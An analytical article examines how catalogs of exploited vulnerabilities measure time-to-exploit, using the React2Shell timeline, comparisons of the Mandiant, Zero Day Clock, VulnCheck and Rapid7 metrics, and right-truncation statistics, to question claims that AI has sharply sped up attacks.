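# Measuring how fast dangerous AI capabilities spread from catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities and AI misuse

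## Exploited vulnerabilities, their catalogs and the claim that attacks are speeding up

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't allow, such as run the outsider's commands or reveal private data. Using the flaw this way is called exploiting it, and the code used is called an exploit. Vendors and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, but there is evidence of attacks on only a small fraction. Several security agencies and firms keep public lists of that fraction. Analysts have found that the time between a flaw becoming public and the first recorded attack is shrinking, on some counts from years to hours, and many of them attribute this to artificial intelligence. But these lists were built mainly to help people decide what to patch. How well they measure speed depends on how a vulnerability gets listed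 and which dates are recorded with it.

### One vulnerability, from report to catalog

React is a free software library that developers use to build websites. On November 29, 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta that an attacker could send a crafted web request to run code on a server that used one part of React. According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw on November 30, and a fix existed on December 1. On December 3, the React team released the fix and announced the flaw together. The flaw had a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale.

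The announcement came with a CVE record, the public entry that gives a vulnerability its standard identifier and a publication date. This one is CVE-2025-55182, but most people call the flaw React2Shell. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE system and the nonprofit MITRE runs it. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can become issuers for products in their own area, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. A published record needs only an identifier, a description and one public reference, and an issuer can reserve a number long before using it. Meta reserved this one in August, 117 days before publication, according to the threat tracker OffSeq (2025). That was months before Davidson reported it, so a reservation date doesn't show when a flaw was found.

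Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning (probing machines to see which have the flaw) and exploitation attempts within hours of the announcement. Working public exploit code began to circulate only after about 30 hours, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Before that, people had been sharing fake exploits, some of which reached vulnerability databases, so some of the earliest attempts may not have worked. But other attacks did damage. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several groups used the flaw within a short time and defaced a website. CISA added React2Shell to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 5, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

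Few vulnerabilities have such complete records. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation and counted how often open, machine-readable records give a date for each event.

| Event | React2Shell | Share of exploited vulnerabilities with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No date in React's timeline | 9.6% |
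| Report to the vendor | November 29, 2025 | 0% |
| Patch | Ready December 1, released December 3 | 15.7% |
| Public disclosure | December 3 | 98.1% |
| First attack | Attempts within hours of disclosure | 99.9%, but mostly catalog listing dates |
| Working public exploit code | About 30 hours after disclosure | 36.4% |
| Listing by CISA | December 5 | Not counted separately |

The discovery figure makes the records look better than they are. All but one of the discovery dates come from Red Hat, a distributor of Linux software, and mark the day Red Hat learned of a flaw. More than half of them fall after the public disclosure. The figure for first attacks is even less reliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates were just the day a catalog listed the vulnerability. Another 875 were first detections, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy machines that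 researchers set up to attract attacks. Honeypots come closest to direct observation, but each records only the attacks aimed at it.

Even React2Shell, which is well documented, has several possible values for time to exploit, the interval from a stated starting date to the first recorded exploitation. It is a few hours if the analyst accepts Cloudflare's sighting and two days if the analyst waits for CISA's listing. Counting to the first working public code gives about 30 hours, but that measures something else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense? (2026)* explains that public exploit code measures the supply of attack technology, while exploitation measures its use. Many flaws with public code are never attacked, and many attacks rely on unpublished code. The recorded times can also be imprecise. The copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025) dates CISA's listing to midnight on December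 5, which is how databases commonly record a day without an hour, so it is weak evidence for claims about hours.

Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before it is published or patched. Such a vulnerability is called a zero-day, and its time to exploit is negative. In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Nobody outside the attacking groups could have dated those first attacks at the time.

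### Who keeps the catalogs

A KEV catalog is a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA set up the best-known one in November 2021 under its order *BOD 22-01*, which gave US federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing the listed vulnerabilities. The catalog held 1,766 entries by early November 2026.

CISA's published criteria for the catalog require a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, usually a patch. Failed attempts and attacks on honeypots count as exploitation, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations that an attack would work do not. Tod Beardsley, who ran the catalog as a section chief at CISA, writes in a 2026 paper for the security company runZero that the software must also matter to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly to include critical infrastructure and some allied governments. He writes that most of the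 evidence comes from outside the agency, from security vendors, incident responders, infrastructure operators and other government bodies, and that some vendors share it much faster than others.

A vulnerability can therefore be attacked often and never appear in CISA's catalog. Beardsley's example is a Windows flaw linked to the BlackLotus malware. It was still missing when he wrote, because it had no straightforward fix and CISA could not realistically order agencies to stop using Windows. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger KEV catalog that doesn't require a remedy or a tie to federal interests, and it often lists vulnerabilities sooner. Other catalogs include a feed of attacks on honeypots run by the nonprofit Shadowserver. Catalogs use different sources and thresholds, so they can differ on when an exploitation first became known, or whether it happened at all.

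The date on which CISA lists a vulnerability is an unreliable guide to when exploitation began. In May CISA (2026) added seven vulnerabilities on evidence of active exploitation, including a Windows flaw whose identifier dates from 2008. Treating that listing as the first attack would imply that attackers needed almost 18 years. This case is extreme, but long gaps are common. *ThreatLens (2026)*, which describes a system for ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, reports a median of 639 days between publication and CISA's listing in its data, and warns against treating the listing as the start of exploitation. Listing dates also reflect CISA's working week. By Beardsley's count, about a third of all additions fell on a Wednesday and only one fell on a weekend.

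Despite these limits, the catalog is useful to federal system administrators, who need to know that people are attacking a flaw now and have little use for the date of the first attack. It also still shapes US policy. In June, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that uses a vulnerability's presence in the catalog as one factor in setting patch priorities. ExecutiveGov reported that this directive revoked the 2021 one.

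### The claim that AI has sped attacks up

The most widely circulated figures are dramatic. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* gives a median of 771 days in 2018, four hours in 2024 and zero in 2025. However, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the Clock dates the first public exploit artefact.

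Many readers and some governments link such numbers to AI. Tom's Hardware presented the Clock as a measure of AI's effects on software security. In June 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, which says AI is "shrinking the window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation ever more quickly". CISA's directive of the same month was more careful, saying only that AI "may further narrow" the time defenders have.

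If the inference holds, the catalogs can also measure how fast a dangerous AI capability spreads. That would help in judging restrictions like the one the AI company Anthropic imposed in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, to selected partners. How much time such a restriction gains depends on how soon everyone else has the same capability. But the inference treats three questions as one, and each needs different evidence.

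Whether exploitation has become faster depends on how it is measured, and the answer is less clear than headlines suggest. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked only at vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. The median time from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no noticeable shortening. The Five Eyes wording is harder to check because it starts the interval at discovery. Public records date discovery for fewer than one in ten exploited vulnerabilities, and those dates are usually from a distributor's point of view.

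Most of the fall in time to exploitation came too early for systems built on large language models to have caused it, so it must have another explanation, whether a real change in attackers' habits or a change in the data. Lbath and colleagues point out that Mandiant's mean had already fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before such systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The Clock's median had also dropped to about six days by 2023, and the first exploits by a language model in its own chronology date from 2024. Kutscher reports that attackers are using AI in their operations, but writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

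The diffusion lag is the time from the first demonstration of an AI capability to its use by a wider group, such as criminals. The tools spread quickly. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took about ten months to match the first systems that could find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help. In one comparison by Anthropic, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, which had reached partners four months before GLM 5.3 was released. But the lag also includes the time attackers take to start using available tools. Incidents confirm that attackers have used AI agents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to these agents.

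The speed of attacks can change independently of how widely attackers use AI. Attackers could get faster by sharing exploits more efficiently, with no AI involved. They could also adopt AI widely without changing the time to exploit, if they used it to attack more targets or write better phishing messages. The trend in the catalogs, whether steep or flat, is therefore weak evidence about how far dangerous AI capabilities have spread.

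### The likeness to disease surveillance

Epidemiologists have long used similar data to estimate the delay between two events, such as the incubation period, which runs from infection to first symptoms. Infections usually go unnoticed until the patient falls ill, and the health authority learns of the case later still. For vulnerabilities, publication corresponds to infection, first exploitation to first symptoms, and the catalog listing to the report to the health authority. Negative delays occur in epidemiology too, since a person can show symptoms before the patient who infected them (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*).

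A cohort of vulnerabilities is all those published in the same period, regardless of whether or when attackers exploited them. Similarly, all the washing machines sold in 2024 form a cohort, whether they break down after a month, after ten years or never. Follow-up is the time between a vulnerability's publication and the day someone reads the catalog. For a washing machine, it is the time between purchase and the day someone checks whether the machine has broken down. If someone checks on January 1, 2027, a machine bought three years earlier has three years of follow-up, and one bought a month earlier has one month.

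Now suppose a repair shop estimates how long machines last from the ones customers bring in. Of the machines sold last month, the shop sees only those that failed within a month. It doesn't know how many others are still running, so last month's machines seem to fail much sooner than they really do. This is right truncation, in which the data leave out every case whose event happens after the day the data are read. Charniga and colleagues warn that ignoring it can make the average delay look too short.

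The manufacturer has a milder problem because its sales register includes the machines that still work, and it knows that each one's lifespan exceeds its current age. These machines are right-censored, meaning that they are in the data but had not yet failed when observation ended. A KEV catalog read on its own is more like the repair shop's books, because a vulnerability enters it only after someone has exploited it.

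Ascertainment is the share of real events that observers detect and record. A repair shop's records leave out machines that owners fix themselves, and if the shop starts offering free repairs, it will record more breakdowns even though the machines are no worse. Ascertainment can also differ between observers. The attacks on React2Shell were among the most conspicuous of the year, and Cloudflare saw exploitation attempts within hours of disclosure, yet OffSeq's own sensors had recorded no attack traffic for it by December 13, ten days after disclosure.

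The comparison with incubation periods is imperfect because they describe only people who fall ill, whereas attackers never touch most vulnerabilities, as far as anyone can tell. The speed of exploitation and the chance of it therefore need separate estimates. Epidemiologists seldom have a list of everyone infected, but security analysts have a dated record for each vulnerability the CVE system names, exploited or not. Joining these records to a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities adds the ones the catalog omits because they have no known exploitation.

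## How time to exploit is calculated and why published figures disagree

Published averages for roughly the same period can differ by a factor of 17. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint calculated an average time to exploit of 745 days for 2020, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44*. Mandiant's average for 2020 and early 2021 was 44 days, Information Security Buzz reported. Flashpoint's average fell to 44 days only in 2025, and by then Mandiant's was below zero.

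The two companies follow much the same attackers, so most of that gap probably comes from how they calculate. An analyst has to choose a starting date, an ending date, a set of vulnerabilities, and a way to reduce many intervals to one number. Mandiant counts from the patch's release. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* counts from the publication of the CVE record, as do the figures for VulnCheck's catalog in *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026). The security company Rapid7 has measured both how soon attackers exploited 50 notable vulnerabilities (Rapid7, 2023) and how soon CISA listed new ones (Rapid7, 2026). *State of Exploit Development*, an older analysis by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, measures how soon exploit code becomes public, whether or not anyone attacks with it.

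| Series | Start | End | Vulnerabilities counted | Statistic and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed exploitation | Those Mandiant tracks as exploited (138 for 2023) | Mean: 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020 to early 2021), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock, early version | CVE publication | First exploit code or exploitation record | Any with a known exploit | Median, with negative values set to zero |
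| Zero Day Clock, May 2026 | CVE publication | First exploitation record, or exploit code for some older flaws | 3,515 listed by CISA or VulnCheck | Median: 771 days (2018), 5.3 (2023), 0 (2025) |
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | 884 first seen exploited in 2025, of any age | Share exploited by publication day: 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025) |
| Rapid7, 2022 data | Public disclosure | First known exploitation | 50 that Rapid7 selected | Median: 1 day |
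| Rapid7, 2025 data | Publication | CISA listing | New, high-severity flaws | Median: 5.0 days, down from 8.5 a year earlier |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Exploited vulnerabilities | Mean: 745 days (2020), 296 (2023), 44 (2025) |
| Unit 42 | Patch | Public exploit code | 11,079 exploits matched to CVE numbers | Mean: 37 days |

Figures from different rows don't form a timeline. Rapid7's median rose from one day for 2022 to five days for 2025, but this doesn't show that attackers slowed down, because the two figures were measured differently. The 2022 figure comes from vulnerabilities that Rapid7 picked for being notable, and a flaw often becomes notable because attackers used it quickly. The 2025 figure includes the time CISA took to list each flaw. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) uses the term "time to known exploitation", which is more accurate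 than "time to exploit" because analysts can only measure the time to an attack that somebody noticed.

### One vulnerability, five answers

Suppose a vendor fixes a flaw on March 2 without explaining what the update is for. A researcher compares the old and new versions to find what changed and publishes exploit code on March 5. A security company sees the first attack on March 8, and VulnCheck's catalog records it under that date. The CVE record comes out on March 10, and CISA lists the flaw on March 31.

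| Measure | Interval | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first observed attack | 6 days |
| Unit 42 | Patch to exploit code | 3 days |
| Zero Day Clock, early version | CVE publication to first exploit of any kind | −5 days, set to 0 for the median |
| Zero Day Clock, May 2026 | CVE publication to first recorded exploitation | −2 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 data | CVE publication to CISA listing | 21 days |

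Mandiant classifies this as an attack on a patched flaw, but the Clock counts it as a zero-day. Mandiant's classification is right for an administrator who installs every update within a day and so was safe, while the Clock's is right for one who waits for CVE records before acting and so was already two days late. If the record had come out with the patch on March 2, the Clock's two figures would have been three days and six days, with no change in what the attackers did. A series that starts at CVE publication therefore also measures how quickly vendors and other issuers publish records.

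### Which vulnerabilities enter Mandiant's mean

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from five days in 2023 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A mean that includes only flaws first exploited after a patch was released can't be negative. If Mandiant had once excluded zero-days and later included them, that change alone could have pushed the mean below zero.

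The successive editions make that unlikely. The first, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), covers 60 vulnerabilities from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. Attackers exploited most of them as zero-days and 42% after a patch. The article plots the interval for each vulnerability but gives no mean, so it's unclear whether the 63 days that later editions report for 2018–19 include zero-days. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* describes the average in the 2021–22 edition as the time to exploit vulnerabilities "before or after" their disclosure. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* uses the same phrase for the 2023 edition, counting from the patch. The means of 32 and five days therefore probably already included zero-days. Adding them could explain part of the early fall from 63 days, but not the later change from a positive to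 a negative mean.

The rule for which vulnerabilities to include did change. Metrick and colleagues included any vulnerability that was exploited or received a CVE number during their study period. The 2021–22 edition covered 246 vulnerabilities disclosed in those two years, and the 2023 edition covered 138 disclosed in 2023, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's security forum. The older rule let in very late attacks. Two of the vulnerabilities that Mandiant first saw exploited in 2019 have CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 and had been patched many years earlier.

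If those two delays were about eight and six years, they would have added about 85 days to a mean over 60 vulnerabilities, which is more than the entire published mean of 63 days. Either Mandiant left out such extreme cases, or the zero-days lowered the mean a lot. Neither vulnerability could have appeared in the data under the newer rule, because a report written in 2024 couldn't include a flaw from 2023 that was exploited six or eight years later. The narrower rule may therefore account for some of the decline.

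Many of the dates are also approximate. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that first exploitation often has no public date, or only a month or a quarter. Mandiant then assumes the latest plausible day, so an attack reported for the second quarter counts as June 30, up to 90 days after it may have happened. This makes attackers look slower than they were, but it would distort the trend only if vague dates had become more or less common.

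### What a negative mean does and doesn't show

Kutscher takes the estimate of minus seven days to mean that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This was already true when the mean was 63 days. Zero-days made up 58% of the vulnerabilities in Mandiant's first edition, 62% in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023, so in all three periods attackers had exploited the median vulnerability before its patch was released.

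Readers often misinterpret Mandiant's mean. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) treats it as a median and so dates the point when zero-days became the typical case several years too late. The SC Media headline *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* applies the five-day mean to zero-days alone, which can't be right because a zero-day's time to exploit is negative.

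The mean is hard to interpret because it combines two quantities. When attackers exploit a patched flaw, the interval is how long they took to do so after the patch. When they exploit a zero-day, it is how long they could use the flaw before the vendor released a fix, which depends mostly on how quickly defenders found the attack and the vendor responded. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch, and spies exploit a tenth flaw for 160 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025, although attackers exploited nine of the ten flaws only after a fix was available. If investigators later learn that the spies began 100 days earlier than first thought, the mean drops to minus 17 days, even though no attacker has become faster.

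The mean also changes with the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days. Suppose attackers always take an average of 100 days to exploit patched flaws and start exploiting zero-days ten days before the patch. If zero-days make up 62% of the total, the mean is about 32 days. At 70% it is 23 days, and at 92% it is just below zero. Mandiant's published mean fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to five in 2023, further than the drop from 32 to 23 in this example, so the change in mix was probably only part of the cause.

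The overall mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to five, but there is no sign that attackers got to patched flaws sooner in the first month after a patch. In the figures from Metrick and colleagues, attackers exploited 12% of all 60 vulnerabilities within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. Among flaws first exploited after a patch, that is about 29% within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine gives 29% and 56%. The difference at one month means little because the groups are small, about 25 flaws in the first edition and 41 in 2023.

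In earlier years, attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of the patched flaws, according to CPO Magazine, but in 2023 they took that long with only two. Such long delays raise a mean considerably, and an analyst who counts too early will miss them.

### How the Zero Day Clock gets its numbers

According to its May 2026 guide, the Clock measures time to exploit from the date a vulnerability is published in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database that republishes CVE records and adds details. It includes only vulnerabilities in CISA's or VulnCheck's KEV catalog, about 1.5% of those published since 2018. The end date is normally the first exploitation date in these catalogs. For vulnerabilities published before 2022, when such dates are scarce, the Clock also uses XDB, VulnCheck's database of public exploit code.

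Five cleaning rules follow:

1. Drop exploitation dates before 2010, which are usually database defaults.
2. Drop any interval below minus 180 days.
3. Assign each vulnerability to the year in its CVE identifier, because the NVD sometimes gives old entries new publication dates.
4. Count an exploitation date on the day of publication as zero if it has no time of day.
5. Leave out years before 2018.

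The guide then calculates the median and a trimmed mean for each year, which discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of intervals and averages the rest. For years with 20 or fewer vulnerabilities, it uses an ordinary mean instead.

Some of these rules affect the trend. The second removes very early attacks, but no rule removes very late ones. It would exclude the average zero-day in Bilge and Dumitraş's study, which had a time to exploit of minus 312 days. The third can put a vulnerability in the wrong year, because an issuer may reserve a number in one year and publish the record in the next.

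The use of XDB matters more, because it changes what the field's steepest-looking trend measures partway through. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, VulnCheck's catalog supplies 74% of the ending dates, XDB 19% and CISA 7%. XDB's share is about 670 of the 3,515 vulnerabilities. If all of these have identifiers from before 2022, as the guide's description suggests, they make up nearly half of the 1,413 vulnerabilities in those years. For 2018 to 2021, the Clock therefore largely measures how soon exploit code became public. For later years, it measures how soon a catalog recorded exploitation, and many of those dates are really the day the vulnerability was listed.

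An early "About" page of the Zero Day Clock describes another method, in which the interval ends at the "first working exploit". Its sources include the creation dates of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw but may be useless in a real attack. Any vulnerability with a known exploit could be included, whether or not it had been used in an attack. Under the May 2026 rules, a vulnerability must be in a KEV catalog, and GitHub dates no longer count. *Certifying Ghosts* describes the Clock as dating the first public exploit artefact, which fits the early version well but fits the later one only for vulnerabilities dated by XDB.

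The early version also set negative intervals to zero before taking medians, a rule that the later guide doesn't repeat. The rule changes only negative medians, which become zero, so the median can't fall below zero however many zero-days there are.

According to the Clock's site, an independent agent repeated the calculation on May 11, 2026, and every check passed. The checks test whether the published numbers follow from the data and the rules, not whether the dates in the catalogs are the dates of attacks.

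### Martin's criticism of the definitions

Brian Martin, who works on Flashpoint's commercial vulnerability database, VulnDB, pointed out in *Zero Day Clock* (March 2026, written as jericho) that the site defined its measure in two ways. The two definitions had different start and end points. On the main page, the interval ran from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation. On the page of signatories, it ran from public disclosure to the availability of a confirmed exploit.

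He objected most to the starting date. Neither CVE records nor the NVD gives the date when a flaw first became public, and by his account a CVE number can arrive as much as ten years later. To show how misleading an identifier can be, he cited a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has an identifier from 1999. When a record comes out late, an attack that followed disclosure can look like a zero-day. Martin wrote that the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB had 89. He concluded that the chart mostly shows skewed data, but conceded that this was nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

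Part of the gap between 320 and 89 probably comes from definitions, since the Clock counts any flaw exploited on the day of publication as a zero-day. Martin has a competing product, and he dates the start of CISA's catalog almost a year too late. But his main point about dates is sound, and the invented example above shows how easily the choice of date can turn a positive interval into a negative one.

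It is more doubtful that bad disclosure dates explain the Clock's *trend*. VulnDB records when flaws became public, and Flashpoint's average time to exploit still fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. If Flashpoint calculated that average from VulnDB's dates, a steep decline appears even with better starting dates, so either the decline is real or both series share some other bias.

The site's wording has since changed, though Martin's post may not be the reason. A later copy of *The Signatories* ends the interval at the first confirmed signal of exploitation, as the main page does. It continues to treat the NVD's publication date as the date of public disclosure, so his objection to the starting date still applies.

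### Mean against median

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of dates. These are the Zero Day Clock's figures for selected years:

| Year of CVE identifier | Vulnerabilities | Exploited by publication day | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 19% | 771 | 830 |
| 2021 | 486 | 31% | 68 | 304 |
| 2022 | 450 | 34% | 68 | 263 |
| 2023 | 505 | 42% | 5.3 | 127 |
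| 2024 | 620 | 48% | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | 483 | 54% | 0.0 | 21 |

For 2023, the mean time to exploit is 24 times the median, even after the guide discards the most extreme intervals. Both figures are correct because attackers exploited half of that year's listed vulnerabilities within about five days of publication but took much longer to exploit some of the others, which raised the mean to four months. From 2018 to 2023, the median fell by a factor of about 145 and the mean by a factor of less than seven.

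The median time to exploit fell so fast because the share of vulnerabilities exploited on or before publication day was approaching half. Between 2022 and 2024, that share rose from 34% to 48%, while the median fell from 68 days to half a day. Once the share passes 50%, the median is zero or negative. A fairly steady rise in early exploitation can therefore look like a sudden drop in the time defenders have.

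A median of half a day is also more precise than the data allow, because most exploitation dates have no hour and default to midnight. If a record comes out at noon on Monday and a catalog dates the exploitation to Tuesday, the calculated interval is 12 hours, no matter when on Tuesday the attack took place. The Clock's own pages give different figures for 2024, with half a day in the guide and four hours in *The Collapse*.

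Rapid7's recent figures also show a wide gap between the median and the mean. The median time to CISA's listing fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, and xm4ch1ne reports that the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. Both suggest faster listing, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable shortening when they excluded listings that took more than 90 days. As with Mandiant's data, the result depends on how the analyst treats slow cases.

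### The same attacks in different totals

The Clock and Garrity disagree about 2025, even though VulnCheck's catalog supplies most of the Clock's dates. The Clock reports that 54% of vulnerabilities were exploited by publication day, and Garrity reports 28.96%. The Clock's median time to exploit reached zero, while Garrity describes the timing of exploitation as "highly consistent" between 2024 and 2025, although his share rose from 23.6%.

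The number of early attacks is nearly the same in both. Fifty-four percent of the Clock's 483 vulnerabilities is about 261, and 28.96% of Garrity's 884 is 256. The two groups won't match exactly, because the Clock goes by the year in the identifier and Garrity by the year of first exploitation. The percentages differ mainly because the totals do. Garrity counts every vulnerability with its first evidence of exploitation in 2025, including flaws that had been public for years. The Clock counts only those with a 2025 identifier, and because of right truncation, its total is still missing the ones that will first be exploited later.

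## Why recent vulnerabilities seem to be exploited faster

The exploitations still missing from a recent year's total are the slow ones. For example, if a flaw published in early 2025 is first exploited in late 2026, the exploitation took more than a year. Comparing 2018 with 2025 therefore means comparing a nearly complete record with one that contains mostly fast cases. The difference is largest for the newest years, which are the ones that appear in headlines.

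### How a catalog loses its slow cases

Right truncation, the problem of the repair shop that sees only broken machines, can be written as a formula for a cohort of vulnerabilities. Take all the flaws published on one day that attackers will exploit sooner or later, and let F(t) be the share they exploit within t days of publication. Zero-days count from the start, so F(0) is already above zero, and F(t) approaches 1 as t grows. If someone reads the catalog after a follow-up of L days, it contains only the share F(L) of these flaws. Among the flaws it contains, the share exploited within t days is

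F(t) / F(L), for any t up to L.

Since F(L) is less than 1, this is larger than the true share F(t). Suppose attackers exploit 40 of 100 flaws within a month, 80 within a year, and the rest later. The true share exploited within a month is 40%. After one year of follow-up, the catalog contains 80 flaws, so the share appears to be 50%. After only one month, it contains just the first 40, so the share appears to be 100%.

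The catalog also doesn't directly show how much is missing. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) shows that, without further assumptions, such data reveal only the ratio F(t)/F(L), and F(L) could be anywhere between zero and one. A young cohort full of fast exploitations could mean that attackers now strike quickly or not at all, or equally that most of the attacks are still to come. Statistical estimators can correct for truncation, but only with older cohorts or assumptions about the slow cases.

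Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* expresses it as a condition that, in every case, the time to the reaction can't exceed the time from the start of treatment to the analysis. These reports resemble a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities more closely than the repair shop example does, because each one depends on someone noticing the event and choosing to report it.

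### Attackers who never change

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Attackers behave the same way every year. They exploit 30% of the vulnerabilities in each cohort 60 days before publication and the rest after publication, with delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 days. This means that an unexploited flaw has the same chance of being exploited the next day, however long it has been public. The true median time to exploit is 168 days and the mean is 332 days.

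Now someone reads the catalog on a single day, when the cohorts have been followed for different lengths of time. Negative medians are set to zero, as in the early version of the Zero Day Clock.

| Follow-up | Share of eventual exploitations in the catalog | Zero-days as a share of those listed | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 99.8% | 30% | 167 | 326 |
| 2 years | 84% | 36% | 93 | 158 |
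| 1 year | 66% | 45% | 23 | 61 |
| Half a year | 51% | 58% | 0 | 1 |
| 90 days | 42% | 72% | 0 | −31 |

On a chart, the median would appear to fall from several months to zero. It is zero for every cohort with less than about 280 days of follow-up, because zero-days make up at least half of the listed flaws in those cohorts. The decline is smooth, so a close fit to a smooth curve doesn't make a trend more believable.

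Public records contain delays as long as those in the example. Among the vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date as exploited after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days, and a quarter of the delays were longer than about 1,317 days. An exponential distribution with a mean of 500 days has a median of 347 days and a quarter of its delays above 693 days, so it has fewer very long delays. Most of the recorded dates are catalog listing dates, though, so the real delays were shorter than the recorded ones.

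The zero-day share in the example rises from 30% to 72% although the true share never changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports almost the same rise in the Clock's data, from 31% in 2021 to 73.2% in 2026. A rise of this size can therefore occur without any change in what attackers do, though the close match is partly luck and doesn't prove that the real share stayed the same.

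Truncation can't explain all of the Clock's decline. In the example, the median is still about 131 days with three years of follow-up. The Clock's 2023 cohort had about three years of follow-up in May 2026, but its median was 5.3 days. Most of the fall up to 2023 must therefore have another cause, such as faster attackers or changes in how the catalogs record exploitation.

Counts help to separate these possibilities, because truncation removes slow exploitations and leaves the early ones in place. Multiplying the yearly totals in the Zero Day Clock guide by its zero-day shares gives the following:

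| Year of CVE identifier | Exploited by publication day | Exploited later | Share exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 151 | 335 | 31% |
| 2024 | 298 | 322 | 48% |
| 2025 | 261 | 222 | 54% |

Between 2021 and 2024, the number of early exploitations nearly doubled. Truncation can't add early cases, so either attackers exploited more flaws early or observers recorded more of the early exploitations. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of early exploitations fell. Their share still rose, but only because the number of later exploitations fell by a larger proportion, as it would if many of them hadn't happened yet.

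### Whether truncation can make an average negative

Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, reported in August that the Clock's mean for 2026 had fallen to minus 23 hours. He was writing for StackHawk, which sells application-testing tools. He acknowledged that truncation makes recent figures too low, since a flaw disclosed in spring 2026 and exploited in 2029 can't be in the data yet. But he argued that this bias "can only pull a number toward zero" and can't make it negative, so more data would change the size of the figure but not its sign.

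This is true of a single vulnerability because, if the dates are right, its time to exploit can be negative only if an attack came before publication. It would also be true of an average if there were no zero-days, because an average of positive numbers is positive. But it isn't true of an average over a mix of zero-days and later exploitations.

Of 1,000 vulnerabilities in the example, attackers exploit 300 of them 60 days before publication and the other 700 an average of 500 days after it. Counting days before publication as negative, the delays total 350,000 minus 18,000 days, so the true mean is 332 days. But 90 days after publication, attackers have exploited only about 115 of the 700, after an average of 44 days. The catalog then holds about 415 vulnerabilities whose delays total about 5,000 minus 18,000 days, so their mean is about minus 31 days.

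Truncation can change the sign of the mean as well as its size. In this example, it alone turns a mean of almost a year into a negative number. As follow-up gets shorter, the mean falls toward the zero-day average of minus 60 days. It is negative for any cohort with less than about 180 days of follow-up and becomes positive as slower cases are added.

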